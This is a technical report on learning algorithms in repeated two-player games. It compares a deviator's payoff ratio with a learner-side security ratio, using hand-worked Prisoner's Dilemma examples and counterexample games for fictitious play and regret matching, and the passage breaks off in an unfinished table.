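# Security of learning algorithms in repeated games: a learner's payoff under deviation compared with its payoff against itself

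## Repeated games, learning algorithms and deviation

A learning algorithm for a repeated game is a rule that maps a player's observations so far to its next action, which may be random. Game theorists have studied such rules since 1951, when George Brown proposed fictitious play, and companies now use learning software in automated trading and online auctions. Researchers usually judge an algorithm by self-play, in which every player runs it, and check whether play settles at an equilibrium of the game. This test does not show whether a player would gain by switching to another algorithm while its opponent keeps the original, a question that Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) study in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*. It also does not show how much of its self-play payoff the opponent would keep after such a switch.

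### The stage game

A stage game is the one-round game that the players go on to repeat. It consists of two players, a finite set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every pair of actions. The running example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0.5, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

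All the payoffs are positive because the measures in the next section divide one payoff by another. Bajaj and colleagues impose the same condition.

A player can pick one action for certain (a pure strategy) or draw its action from a probability distribution (a mixed strategy). Payoffs from mixed strategies are expected values, so if Row tosses a fair coin to choose between its two actions while Column defects, Row's payoff is 0.75. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this game, defecting pays 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0.5 against a defector. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

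### Repetition, long-run payoff and deviation

In the repeated game, the two players play the same stage game infinitely many times. A strategy assigns a probability distribution over the next action to every possible history of play. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, treat a learning algorithm as such a strategy. "Always defect" and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, are also strategies in this sense. A learning algorithm differs from them mainly in being more general, since the same rule has to work in many different stage games, often for a player who does not know the payoffs at the start.

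The long-run payoff of player i, when i runs algorithm A and the other player runs B, is

U_i(A, B) = lim inf (T → ∞) of E[ (1/T) × (sum of i's payoffs in rounds 1 to T) ].

The expectation averages over the players' random choices. The limit inferior is the lowest value to which the average payoff keeps returning, and it exists even if the average payoff never converges. No finite stretch of play affects it, so a player can take losses for a thousand rounds as part of some scheme without lowering its long-run payoff. This assumption favours patient opponents.

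In self-play, both players use A, and player i's payoff is U_i(A, A). A player deviates by using any other algorithm for some or all of the game while the other player keeps to A. The definition does not limit what the deviator may know or compute.

Two algorithms can behave identically in self-play but respond very differently when an opponent deviates. If both players always cooperate, each earns 3 per round. If both play grim trigger, each also earns 3, and the record of play is the same in every round. Now suppose one player switches to always defecting. Against the unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 per round and its opponent earns 0.5. Against grim trigger, it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, so its long-run average payoff is 1.

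### Two learning rules, worked by hand

A player running fictitious play counts how often the other player has used each action, treats those frequencies as a mixed strategy, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff against it:

action in round t = the a that maximises R_i(a, f),

where R_i is the player's own payoff function and f holds the other player's action frequencies up to round t − 1. The formula leaves the opening action free. Say that both players happen to cooperate in round 1 of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

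| Round | Other's past cooperation | Expected payoff, cooperate | Expected payoff, defect | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | – | – | cooperate | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | defect | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1.75 | 3 | defect | 1 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | defect | 1 |

Defection is the best response to every possible frequency of the opponent's actions, so the learner keeps defecting forever. The average payoff after T rounds is 1 + 2/T, and the self-play payoff is 1.

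Regret matching instead tracks the average regret of each action a, which is the payoff a would have earned against the other player's actual actions minus the payoff the player received, averaged over all rounds so far. It then sets negative regrets to zero and chooses each action with probability proportional to its remaining regret. If no regret is positive, it chooses uniformly at random. Suppose both players' opening coin tosses come up "cooperate".

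| After round | Both players' action | Regret for cooperating | Regret for defecting | Chance of defecting next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | defect | −0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | defect | −0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | defect | −0.375 | 0.5 | 1 |

The regret for defecting shrinks like 2/T but remains the only positive regret, so the player defects from round 2 onwards. If a player's opening toss had come up "defect", it would have had no positive regret and would have kept tossing until it first cooperated. In either case, with probability one, each player cooperates exactly once in an infinite game, and the self-play payoff is again 1.

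### External regret

A player's external regret after T rounds is the average payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the average payoff the player received. A no-regret learner is one whose external regret falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other player does. James Hannan proved in 1957 that such learners exist.

Regret matching in the form above is one of them. The result comes from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, though the main procedure there is a different rule with the same name. Under that rule, a player switches from its latest action j to another action k with a probability proportional to what it would have gained by playing k in every past round in which it played j. If all players follow the rule, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a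 probability distribution over pairs of actions. When a pair is drawn and each player is told only its own action, each does best to play that action if the other does the same. Bajaj and colleagues give the simpler formula but attribute to it the second rule's convergence to correlated equilibrium. This mix-up does little harm with two actions per player, because the two rules' notions of regret then coincide, but they can differ with three or more.

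Fictitious play carries no such guarantee, as Hart and Mas-Colell stress. In a game with actions A and B that pays each player 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match, two fictitious players who start with the same expectations will both choose B, then both A, then both B again, and always earn 0. Playing the same action every round against that alternating opponent would have paid 1 every second round, so each player has an external regret of one half per round. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, describe such miscoordination as a general problem for fictitious play, particularly in self-play.

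A learner can have low regret and still earn little, because regret is calculated as if the opponent would have played the same actions whatever the learner did. Two grim-trigger players who always cooperate each have an external regret of 2 per round, because defecting against those same cooperative actions would have earned 5 instead of 3. Two players who always defect have no regret, but they earn a third as much as the grim-trigger players.

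### Security value and minimax punishment

A player's security value is the most it can guarantee itself per round whatever the other player does. Row chooses a mixed strategy x first, on the assumption that Column will answer with the mixed strategy y that is worst for Row:

security value of Row = max over x of min over y of R_Row(x, y).

Minimax punishment reverses the roles. Column looks for the strategy that holds Row's payoff as low as possible, given that Row will respond as well as it can:

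minimax value of Row = min over y of max over x of R_Row(x, y).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let Row cooperate with probability p. Row does worst when Column defects, which gives Row an expected payoff of 0.5p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.5p. This is largest at p = 0, so Row's security value is 1. Now let Column cooperate with probability q. Row's best reply is to defect, which gives an expected payoff of 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Column minimizes this by setting q = 0, so the minimax value is also 1.

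The two values are equal in every finite two-player game if players can mix. Both depend only on Row's payoffs, so they stay the same if we set Column's payoff to the negative of Row's. The game is then zero-sum, and John von Neumann's 1928 theorem applies. Under the theorem, as given in the University of British Columbia's *Mixed Strategies; Maxmin* (2008), each player's equilibrium payoff equals both its maximin and its minimax value. Without mixing, the two values can differ. If each player has two actions, and Row earns 3 when they match and 1 when they differ, then any single action Row fixes in advance guarantees only 1, while any single action Column fixes in advance lets Row earn 3. When the players choose by fair coin toss, both values are 2.

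In a repeated game, an opponent that punishes in every round, regardless of its own payoff, can hold a player's long-run payoff down to the security value but no lower, if the player responds sensibly. A no-regret learner always earns at least its security value in the long run, because it does at least as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. That action does at least as well as any mixed strategy, including the safest one, which would have earned at least the security value on average against the opponent's actual play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this guarantees the learner a long-run average of at least 1 per round, while two cooperating players earn 3 each.

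### What the players can observe

Column can compute the punishment above only if it knows Row's payoffs. If Row did better when Column defected, the same "punishment" would be a reward. The algorithms players can run therefore depend on what they observe about each other.

Under perfect monitoring, each player observes both players' actions and payoffs after every round. Even if the players know nothing about the game at first, in a stage game with two actions each they can fill in both payoff tables in four rounds by trying every pair of actions once. Under imperfect monitoring, a player observes both actions but only its own payoff. Brafman and Tennenholtz add "strict imperfect monitoring", in which a player observes only its own action and payoff. Economists often use "perfect monitoring" to mean observing actions alone, as Schipper (2021) does in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*.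 This report uses Brafman and Tennenholtz's narrower definition, which Bajaj and colleagues share.

Fictitious play and regret matching both work under imperfect monitoring if the player knows its own payoff table, since each rule requires the other player's actions and the payoffs that untried actions would have brought. Neither uses the other player's payoffs, and Schipper calls such algorithms "uncoupled". In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell modify regret matching for players who know only their own set of actions and the payoffs they have received.

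### Why convergence in self-play is not enough

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cannot profit by deviating from fictitious play or regret matching. Either learner eventually defects for ever, whatever its opponent does, and the deviator can then earn at most 1, the same as in self-play. This result relies on a special feature of the game, which is that the learner's best action does not depend on what it has seen. It therefore doesn't show that an algorithm which finds the Nash equilibrium is safe to adopt in general.

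Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, give a small game in which it does:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

In any single round, Down is better for Row whatever Column plays, and Column's best reply to Down is Left. Two players using fictitious play therefore converge to Down and Left, the Nash equilibrium, where Row earns 2. If Row switches permanently to Up after ten rounds of this equilibrium, Column prefers Right once Up makes up more than a third of Row's past actions, which happens after six rounds of Up. Row earns 1 instead of 2 in those six rounds and 3 in every round afterwards. Row's long-run payoff therefore rises from 2 to 3, although Up is never a best reply in the stage game.

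In a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, no player can gain by deviating while the opponent's strategy stays fixed. But a learner changes its strategy in response to past play, so a deviator can influence that strategy through its own actions. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning cannot be separated from teaching when there are several players.

Here the teaching happens to help the pupil, since Column's payoff also rises, from 1 to 2. Schipper has an example that goes the other way, with players he calls Rowena and Colin:

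| | Colin: left | Colin: right |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena: top | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena: bottom | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Top is Rowena's dominant action, and the only equilibrium is top and right, which gives each player 13. Now consider a second game that differs only in Rowena's payoffs from bottom, which are 17 against left and 14 against right instead of 15 and 9. Bottom is dominant for her in this game, and the equilibrium is bottom and left. Colin's payoffs are the same in both games. Suppose he runs any uncoupled algorithm that reaches the equilibrium of each game in self-play. Rowena can then play the original game as the algorithm would play for her in the second game. Colin's algorithm receives the same inputs as it would in the second game, so he ends up playing left. Rowena earns 15 instead of 13, while Colin's payoff drops from 13 to 7.

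The argument requires only that Colin's algorithm ignores Rowena's payoffs and converges. Better convergence would not help him, since Rowena relies on it. She needs to know, or find out, enough about Colin's payoffs to see that the trick is worth playing.

How much security against deviating opponents matters depends on what the algorithm is for. Hart and Mas-Colell acknowledge that an adversary who knows their main procedure could keep its user's regrets positive, but they set such opponents aside because their subject is simple adaptive behaviour. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain how ordinary people who all learn in roughly the same way might move towards equilibrium. Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that this reasoning fails for artificial agents, because different designers build them and nobody has reason to expect those designers to pick the same algorithm. The choice of algorithm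 is itself a move in a game among the designers.

On that view, an algorithm A is an equilibrium choice in a given game only if U_i(B, A) ≤ U_i(A, A) for each player i and every alternative B. Brafman and Tennenholtz call an algorithm that satisfies this condition in every game of a class a "learning equilibrium". Convergence in self-play concerns only the right-hand side, which is player i's payoff when every player uses A.

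## How the payoff ratios are defined and what they measure

An algorithm fails Brafman and Tennenholtz's condition for a learning equilibrium whether a deviating player could gain one per cent or a hundredfold, and for some classes of games no algorithm meets it. Bajaj and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much a player can gain by deviating, so that system designers, who still have to choose an algorithm, can compare ones that fail the condition.

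### The rationality ratio

Suppose a designer prescribes algorithm A to both players, and player i runs A′ instead. The rationality ratio of A for this deviation is

s(A′, A) = U_i(A′, A) / U_i(A, A).

This is the deviator's long-run payoff divided by its self-play payoff. For a constant c ≥ 1, Bajaj and colleagues call A c-rational if, for either player,

sup over G and A′ of s(A′, A) ≤ c.

The supremum is the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds across all two-player stage games G with positive payoffs and all algorithms A′. If an algorithm is 2-rational, for example, deviating from it can at most double a player's payoff. If c = 1, A is "perfectly rational". No player can then gain by deviating in any of these games, so A is a learning equilibrium for the whole class.

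The supremum is never below 1, because a deviator can choose an A′ that behaves exactly as A does. It is also finite within any single game, however poor the algorithm. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, long-run payoffs lie between 0.5 and 5, so no deviation can multiply a player's payoff by more than 10. More generally, every algorithm is M/m-rational on a class of games whose payoffs all lie between a fixed positive minimum m and a fixed maximum M. The c-rationality condition is demanding because a single c has to cover all games, including those where the highest payoff is a million times the lowest.

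### The learner-side ratio

Bajaj and colleagues define no corresponding measure for the player who keeps to A. Its natural form is

U_i(A, A′) / U_i(A, A),

where player i is now the learner and its opponent has switched to A′. The infimum of this ratio over games and deviations is the smallest share of its self-play payoff that the learner can end up with. Security, in this sense, requires that the infimum not fall below some fixed fraction. An algorithm with a fraction of one half would never leave its user with less than half of what it earns against a copy of itself.

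There seems to be no published definition of this ratio under the name "security". The definition above is the counterpart of the rationality ratio. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* uses "security" in a related sense, to mean avoiding exploitation by antagonistic agents. The usual benchmark for that is the security value, which depends only on the game. The learner-side ratio instead uses the algorithm's own self-play payoff, which can be much higher than the security value.

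### Three strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the running example, the worst and best cases over all deviations are easy to find by hand.

| Strategy | Self-play payoff | Learner's lowest payoff | Deviator's highest payoff | Learner-side ratio | Rationality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 1/6 | 5/3 |

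Against an unconditional cooperator, an opponent that always defects produces both extremes. With grim trigger, the two extremes come from different opponents. One that wants a high payoff does best by cooperating forever, which earns it 3 and costs the learner nothing. One that always defects holds the learner to 1 and itself to 1 as well. (If an opponent defected once and then went back to cooperating, the learner would keep defecting and earn 5 per round.)

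Always defect has perfect scores, but it has little to lose because it earns only 1 against itself, the lowest self-play payoff. Grim trigger also guarantees its user a long-run payoff of 1 and earns 3 in self-play, but that higher self-play payoff makes its learner-side ratio a third as large. A low learner-side ratio can therefore reflect either poor protection or good cooperation, so comparing algorithms by these ratios also requires their self-play payoffs.

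### An opponent's incentive and a learner's exposure

The rationality ratio measures a payoff-seeking opponent's incentive to deviate. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) poses the same problem for no-regret learners and notes that it has received little attention compared with the question of what happens when everyone learns. The learner-side ratio measures how much the learner could lose to an opponent, whatever the opponent's motive.

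Which ratio matters depends on who might deviate. Bajaj and colleagues consider the owner of an automated agent who might rewrite its algorithm before play starts. If rewriting would not increase the payoff, the owner leaves the algorithm alone, and the learner never has to carry out any punishment it threatens. They concede that such threats may fail against an adversary that is not trying to maximise its own payoff. A faulty program, or one built for a different purpose, would not respond to them either.

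*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example with many players in which no one has an incentive to deviate, but exposure to a deviation is total. A group of agents is bargaining. If all stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Nobody gains by leaving, alone or in a coalition, and everyone gets the highest payoff in the game when all stay. But if one agent leaves, for whatever reason, the deviator's ratio is 1/2 and the ratio for each agent who stays is 0.

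In a game where the players' payoffs add up to a constant, each ratio determines the other. If two players share 10 per round and each earns 5 in self-play, a deviator that raises its payoff to 6 leaves the learner with 4, so the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. In other games, one ratio need not determine the other. In Schipper's game from the previous section, Rowena's trick produces a ratio of 15/13, or 1.15, for her and 7/13, or 0.54, for Colin. In the game of Shoham and colleagues, Row's teaching produces ratios of 1.5 for Row and 2 for Column.

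*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) separates harm from gain in a learning algorithm designed to maximise the players' total payoff. Each player observes only its own actions and payoffs. A player mostly repeats its action while its payoff is steady. If its payoff changes, it usually starts choosing at random, and it is more likely to settle again when its payoff is high. All players have to settle at the same time, so the chance of settling on a given outcome depends on the sum of their payoffs. When players experiment rarely, they spend almost all their time at the outcome with the highest sum.

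Shah and Marden's Prisoner's Dilemma pays 0.5 each for mutual cooperation and 0.2 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and a lone cooperator 0. In self-play the algorithm reaches mutual cooperation. They then replace one player with three kinds of deviant, and their results translate directly into the two ratios:

| Deviant | Long-run outcome | Learner-side ratio | Deviator's ratio |
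|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn (always cooperates) | Learner defects | 1.6 | 0 |
| Confused (chooses at random) | All four outcomes equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Strategic | Deviant defects, learner cooperates | 0 | 1.6 |

The confused deviant reduces the learner's payoff by a quarter and its own by just as much. The rationality ratio does not capture this loss, because no payoff-seeking opponent would choose to cause it. The strategic deviant runs a modified version of the same algorithm that gives up its action much sooner whenever it earns less than its maximum. Each time it does so, the learner's payoff changes and the learner starts searching again, so play settles only where the deviant earns 0.8. Defecting in every round would not achieve this, because the learner would then defect too.

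### Immunity to deviators

Distributed computing has an older condition on exposure, which Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, introduced in 2006. They call a set of strategies t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off by deviating. In symbols, for every such group T, every strategy τ_T the group might use, and every player i outside it,

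u_i(σ_−T, τ_T) ≥ u_i(σ),

where σ is the prescribed set of strategies and σ_−T the part of it that the remaining players still follow. They pair this with k-resilience, under which no member of a coalition of up to k players gains from a joint deviation. With two players and one deviator, resilience is the ordinary Nash condition, a rationality ratio of at most 1. Immunity to one deviator is a learner-side ratio of at least 1.

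They want immunity because some players in any large system will not respond to incentives as the designer expects. They cite studies of the file-sharing network Gnutella, where almost 70 per cent of users shared no files and the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Sharing brought no apparent benefit and some legal risk, so the people running those hosts must have had other motives. Immunity to t deviators is equivalent to protection against any change in the preferences of up to t players.

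In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, always defect satisfies this severe requirement, but grim trigger and always cooperate do not. Halpern notes that equilibria that are both resilient and immune do not exist in general, but can exist in particular games, especially if the players can use a trusted mediator.

*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) relaxes immunity by allowing a small loss, so a strategy profile is ε-t-immune if every non-deviating player loses less than a fixed amount ε. The learner-side ratio also allows a loss, but as a proportion of the self-play payoff.

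Other relaxations allow the learner to lose payoff only if the deviator loses too. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) describes "secure equilibria", in which no player can reduce another's payoff without also reducing its own. Two grim-trigger players are in such an equilibrium. An opponent can deviate and cut the learner's long-run payoff by two thirds, from 3 to 1, but its own payoff then falls to at most 1.

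*Byzantine Game Theory* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) describes the "Price of Malice", which measures how much a system of self-interested agents deteriorates when malicious ones join it. A system-wide figure can obscure one player's large loss when many others lose little, so it cannot replace a ratio for the individual learner.

### Guaranteed payoff against equilibrium payoff

A closer relative of the learner-side ratio comes from Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, a study whose preliminary version appeared in 2002. Tennenholtz starts from the observation that an equilibrium strategy offers its user no guarantee if the other players fail to play their part. The proposed measure compares what a strategy guarantees with what the player would earn in equilibrium. For a family of games g_1, g_2, ... with a growing number of players, a strategy t of player i is a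 C-competitive safety strategy if

lim (j → ∞) of nash(i, g_j) / val(t, i, g_j) ≤ C.

Here nash is the player's lowest payoff in any equilibrium of the game, and val is the expected payoff that t guarantees whatever the others do. Since val is in the denominator, a smaller C is better. C = 2 means the player can count on half its lowest equilibrium payoff.

In some games, a player can guarantee itself an equilibrium payoff whatever the other player does. Suppose two players each send a message over one of two lines. The fast line is worth 1 and the slow line 0.8 to a player who has it alone, and each is worth half as much to each player if they share it. In the mixed equilibrium, each player picks the fast line with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. If the other player always takes the fast line, the equilibrium strategy yields only 0.6, but choosing the fast line with probability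 4/9 yields 2/3 whatever the other player does. Tennenholtz proves that a player can guarantee an equilibrium payoff in any two-player game with two actions each, no dominated actions and no ties, if the player's safest strategy mixes both actions.

A player's equilibrium payoff can differ from the payoff it can guarantee if its safest strategy is a single action. In one of Tennenholtz's examples, the unique equilibrium pays the row player 52, but that player can guarantee at most 50.

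When many senders use the two lines and the slower line is at least half as fast as the other, a player can guarantee about 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff, so C = 9/8. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, a player can guarantee only 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its equilibrium payoff. That figure assumes that bidders' private valuations are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that bidders never bid more than the item is worth to them.

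Tennenholtz does not cover repeated games, but the comparison extends easily to the running example. The stage game's equilibrium payoff is 1, and always defect and grim trigger both guarantee a long-run payoff of 1, so both have a perfect score of C = 1. The learner-side ratio replaces the equilibrium payoff with the self-play payoff, so it is 1 for always defect and 1/3 for grim trigger.

The equilibrium payoff is the same for every algorithm, so Tennenholtz's measure ranks algorithms by their guaranteed payoff. The self-play payoff is what someone who adopts an algorithm expects to earn if everyone else adopts it too, and the learner-side ratio is the share of that payoff the learner is still guaranteed if others deviate.

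### Scale

Bajaj and colleagues use a ratio rather than a difference because a ratio does not depend on the scale of the payoffs. Their example of an additive measure is game-theoretic regret, the most a player could add to its payoff by deviating. Unlike external regret, it accounts for the opponent's response, so it is 0 for two grim-trigger players. If the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are in dollars, a player who defects against an unconditional cooperator gets 5 per round instead of 3, a gain of 2. In cents, the payoffs are 500 and 300, and the gain is 200. The ratio is 5/3 in either unit.

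Additive measures are still the more standard choice for approximate equilibria, as *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) notes. An ε-equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. But multiplying all payoffs by a large enough constant will push any positive gain above a fixed ε. By the argument in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023), the set of ε-equilibria of a game shrinks towards its set of exact equilibria as the multiplier grows. *Multi-Leader Congestion Games with an Adversary* (2021) uses rescaling to prove that no constant ε can guarantee an additive approximate equilibrium in pure strategies for its class of games. Some of those games have no exact equilibrium in pure strategies, and multiplying their payoffs can rule out an approximate one for any fixed ε.

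The usual fix is to rescale all payoffs to the range from 0 to 1. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2014) describes this as the common assumption in two-player games, made so that ε has a consistent meaning.

A ratio avoids that step only if the algorithm behaves the same way after a change of units. Fictitious play and regret matching do, since doubling a player's payoffs changes neither which action is best nor the proportions between regrets. The algorithm that Shah and Marden study does not, because it adds up payoffs across players. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total, at 1. Halving one player's payoffs lowers that total to 0.75, below the 0.8 total when the other player defects alone. Self-play then moves to that outcome, and the player with the halved payoffs earns 0 instead of the original 0.5. Both ratios for this algorithm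 therefore depend on scale.

### Shift

Adding the same constant to every payoff does change the ratios, even when the players behave exactly as before.

| Constant added | Always cooperate: learner-side | Always cooperate: rationality | Grim trigger: learner-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.49 | 0.004 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

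Adding 100 to every payoff makes an unconditional cooperator look almost perfectly safe, and almost as safe as grim trigger, even though the difference between its self-play payoff and its payoff against a defector is still 2.5.

This is a serious objection, because utilities in game theory usually have no natural zero. They represent a player's preferences over outcomes and gambles, and multiplying them by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which preferences they represent. These changes also preserve a game's equilibria, and *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) uses this fact to group games that differ only superficially. The claim that a deviator increases its utility by two thirds therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of zero, like the claim that 20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C.

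Requiring positive payoffs leaves open where zero should be, but it prevents worse errors. Without this requirement, if a player loses 1 per round in self-play and 2 after deviating, the ratio is 2, which looks like a gain. If the deviation turns the loss of 1 into a profit of 2, the ratio is −2, which satisfies every bound c.

As long as payoffs stay positive, adding a constant to all of them does not change whether a rationality ratio is at most 1. The ratio is at most 1 if and only if the deviator's gain is zero or negative, and the constant does not affect that gain. Perfect rationality and immunity to one deviator therefore do not depend on the choice of zero point, although intermediate values, such as 5/3 or 1/3, do.

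The definition of c-rationality is also less arbitrary than the ratio in any one game, because the supremum covers every game with positive payoffs. For each game, this class also contains the versions with a constant added or subtracted, down to those whose lowest payoff is barely above zero. Take an algorithm that ignores such constants, as fictitious play and regret matching do, and let m be player i's lowest payoff in the table. The algorithm can be c-rational only if, in every game,

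U_i(A′, A) − U_i(A, A) ≤ (c − 1) × (U_i(A, A) − m).

c-rationality requires the gain from deviating to be at most c − 1 times the margin by which the self-play payoff exceeds the worst payoff in the game. Adding a constant to every payoff changes neither side of this condition, because both are differences between payoffs. For always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the condition is 2 ≤ (c − 1) × 2.5, so c must be at least 1.8. In effect, c-rationality measures payoffs from the worst outcome in the table. The condition is hardest to satisfy for algorithms whose self-play payoff is close to the worst payoff, since even a modest gain is then a large multiple of the margin.

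Dividing a difference by the range of payoffs in the game would remove the influence of both scale and shift, but the result would depend on outcomes that may never occur. The range in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 4.5, so a deviator's normalised gain against an unconditional cooperator is 2/4.5, or 0.44, and the cooperator's normalised loss is 0.56. If each player also had a third action that gave both players 500 when both chose it and 0.5 when only one did, the range would be much larger and the normalised gain would fall to 0.004. An unconditional cooperator would never choose that action, so the gain and loss before normalisation would not change, and neither would the two ratios.

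### Payoffs with a true zero

A ratio makes sense when zero payoff means receiving nothing, as it does with money. In *Rational Competitive Analysis*, Tennenholtz describes an agent who has a day to exchange 100 dollars for pounds at a rate that moves unpredictably. A trading rule with a competitive ratio of 2 always delivers at least half as many pounds as the best possible timing would have. A rule with a competitive difference of 20 delivers at most 20 pounds less than the best timing. Both guarantees are meaningful, but the ratio also still applies if the agent starts with 100,000 dollars.

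Throughput also has a true zero, since a line that carries no messages is worth nothing to its user. Delay, energy use and other quantities that players want to minimize have a true zero too, but the ratio must be inverted because lower is better. If a deviating player cuts its average delay from 30 milliseconds to 20, its rationality ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. Profits are harder to use in a ratio because they can be negative, even though they are amounts of money.

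Where no true zero exists, the analyst can supply a reference outcome. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) defines each player's payoff as its surplus over such an outcome, which must be positive. Only the unit of measurement is then arbitrary, so proportional gains become meaningful and absolute gains no longer are. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could refuse to play and receive 0.4 per round. With payoffs measured as surplus over 0.4, always cooperate has a learner-side ratio of 0.1/2.6, or 0.04, and a rationality ratio of 4.6/2.6, or 1.77. Grim trigger's learner-side ratio is 0.23. These ratios still depend on the reference outcome, but readers can at least see what it is and dispute it.

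Even when payoffs are in money, the right zero point depends on what the ratio is used for. The row with 100 added to every payoff could describe two traders who each receive a fixed fee of 100 per round on top of what they earn from each other. An unconditional cooperator facing a defector then loses 2 per cent of its income and 83 per cent of its earnings from the game. The 2 per cent loss is relevant to whether the trader stays solvent, and the 83 per cent loss is relevant to whether its algorithm is good.

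## Counterexample games for fictitious play and regret matching

Neither fictitious play nor regret matching is c-rational for any constant c. Bajaj and colleagues prove this with a small game for each algorithm in which one payoff depends on c. For a given c, one game with a rationality ratio of c + 1 is enough to show that an algorithm is not c-rational. Both games appear in the February 2024 preprint. The journal version from later that year includes the proof for regret matching but omits the one for fictitious play because it is analogous.

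### The game for fictitious play

Row is the learner here, and Column is the player who may deviate:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| Down | 4, 1 | 3, y | 9, 10(c + 1) |

The payoff y can be any number above 10(c + 1). For example, a bottom right payoff of 100 and y = 101 refute the claim that fictitious play is 9-rational.

According to the proof, two fictitious players end up at Up and Left, where Column earns 10. The proof relies on a 2005 convergence theorem by Ulrich Berger. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) lists that theorem as covering nondegenerate games in which one player has two actions, including this one. But convergence to a Nash equilibrium determines the self-play payoff only if the game has a single equilibrium, so the equilibrium's uniqueness needs checking too.

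The game has a single equilibrium, (Up, Left). Middle gives Column more than Right in both rows (7 against 2, and y against 10(c + 1)), so a Column player using fictitious play never chooses Right after the first round. Without Right, Up gives Row more than Down in both remaining columns (6 against 4, and 10 against 3). Column's best reply to Up is Left, which gives 10 instead of 7 or 2.

An unlucky opening can delay this outcome but not prevent it. Suppose c = 9, y = 101, and the players open with Down and Right. Row plays Down once more in reply to Right, then switches permanently to Up. Column has now seen Down twice, so it plays Middle for the chance of getting 101 against Down, until Row has played Up 67 times. After that, the players get 6 and 10 in every round, so their long-run self-play payoffs are those given in the proof.

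Suppose Column plays Right in every round. Row's best reply is Down, which gives Row 9 instead of 8, and Row chooses it from round 2 onwards. Column earns 10(c + 1) per round instead of 10, so the rationality ratio is c + 1.

Row's payoff also rises, from 6 to 9, so the learner-side ratio is 1.5 however large c is. Both players prefer the outcome under deviation to the self-play equilibrium, so the huge ratio in this game mostly reflects how poor that equilibrium is and is not evidence that fictitious play exposes its user to harm.

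### The game for regret matching

In the second game, Row deviates and Column is the learner:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5(c + 1), 2 | 1, 1 |
| Down | y, 1 | 5, 5 |

This time y is any number above 5(c + 1), which makes Down the dominant action for Row. Column prefers Left against Up and Right against Down, so the only Nash equilibrium is (Down, Right).

Two regret-matching players do reach it. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a regret-matching player with a dominant action plays its other action exactly once, so Column faces Down in every round but one. Against Down, each play of Left raises Column's total regret for Right by 4, and each play of Right lowers its total regret for Left by 4. The single round of Up changes one of these totals by only 1, so its effect does not last. With probability one, Column eventually has positive regret only for Right and plays it forever, so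 each player's long-run payoff is 5.

Suppose instead that Row plays Up in every round. Left now pays Column 2 and Right pays 1. A round in which Column plays Left adds 1 − 2 = −1 to its total regret for Right, and a round in which it plays Right adds 2 − 1 = 1 to its total regret for Left. Here are the average regrets if Column's first two coin tosses come up Left and then Right:

| After round | Column's action | Regret for Left | Regret for Right | Chance of Left next |
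|---|---|---|---|---|
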